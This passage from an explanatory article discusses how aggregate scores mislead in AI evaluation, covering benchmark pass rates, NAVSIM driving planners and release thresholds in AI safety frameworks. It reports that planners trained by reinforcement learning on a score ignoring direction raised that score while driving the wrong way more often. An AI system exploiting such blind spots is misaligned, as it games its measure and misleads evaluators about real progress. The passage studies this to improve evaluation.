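Changing the required average had a much larger effect. Lowering it from 85 to 75 per cent raised the pass rate to 53.86 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent lowered the pass rate to 7.38 per cent. Rankings were again fairly stable between 75 and 90 per cent. But one agent ranked seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate, so it must have produced more finished work than one would expect from its average. Publishing both figures would let readers see such differences.

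A single score can also mislead when a benchmark compares models with people. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which tests agents on computer science research and development, an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. Some attempts beat the human reference solution's final score without passing, and others passed with a final score no higher than the reference's.

### Evaluating with the rule used in training

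An evaluation that combines scores in the same way as the training reward makes the same trade-offs between objectives. In the mathematics table, the overall score is the fixed-weight run's reward divided by three, apart from a difference in scale. That run lost accuracy but did better on format and length, which an equally weighted evaluation counts as a net improvement.

NAVSIM provides a larger test of this problem because some developers now use its score as a reward. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) first tested the original score on 42 pairs of routes they had made. The routes in each pair were alike except that one went the wrong way down a lane, for 8.8 metres on average. The average scores of the two groups differed by only 0.000019 because the score gives no weight to direction.

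They then compared planners that had learned by imitating human drivers with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on the original score. They also scored the same routes with the second version's formula:

| Planner | Original score | Second version's formula | Driving direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.980 → 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.842 → 0.859 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
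| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.946 → 0.963 |

Both ReCogDrive planners scored higher after training but kept to the correct direction less often. Their gains were about half as large under the second formula, so the original score overstated their improvement. An objective left out of the score can get worse, but it doesn't have to. NoRD improved on direction as well and kept most of its gain, though Zhu and colleagues point out that its starting score was lower, which left more room for general improvement.

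An objective can also get worse even when the evaluation includes it. NAVSIM's comfort check is a pass-or-fail test, and planners failed it in only 0.14 per cent of cases. After training, ReCogDrive-2B's planned routes changed direction much more erratically, and a measure of this jitter rose from 0.50 to 1.69. The simulation smooths the planned route before scoring it, and most of the remaining jitter falls within the comfort check's limits. A separate pass rate for comfort would therefore not have revealed the change, which was visible in the continuous measure.

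Developers can reduce these risks by reporting the score for each objective separately, on its original scale where possible, and by including criteria that training never used. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that testing a model only with the kind of rubric it trained on can't reveal whether it has learned to offset low scores on some objectives with high scores on others.

Criteria also stop being held out once developers use them to choose between versions of a model, because repeatedly picking the version with the best result is a slow form of training on the test. Garre and colleagues therefore keep 67 of their 70 tasks private and ask developers not to train on the three public ones or use them to choose versions.

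A longer table lets a developer emphasise whichever column looks best. Developers would prevent this by choosing the main rule and any thresholds before seeing the results. Readers could still use the other columns to check how much the conclusion depends on that rule. If the developer also publishes the verdicts for each response, readers can calculate the share of responses that met every requirement they consider essential.

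### Thresholds for releasing a model

Developers already use separate thresholds when deciding whether to release a powerful model. A model's weakness at hacking should not offset a serious risk that it could help someone build a biological weapon. In its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low in three areas and medium in persuasion. It rated the overall risk as medium because it used the highest rating in any area instead of an average.

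The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers three main areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High in one area needs sufficient safeguards against that risk before release, regardless of its results in the others. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

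The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" for several risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and requires a review of the safeguards when a model reaches one of these levels. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for companies that sign its safety chapter to define risk levels for each serious danger they identify. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

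These thresholds depend much more on judgement than the ones in a training reward. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. No single test measures that, so the company's experts have to weigh several kinds of evidence, and a reassuring result on one test may offset a worrying one on another. An internal group then advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. Under the EU code, companies propose their own risk levels and judge whether the overall risk is acceptable as well as each separate one. Separate thresholds stop a low risk in one area from offsetting a high risk in another, but people still decide how to combine the evidence within each area.
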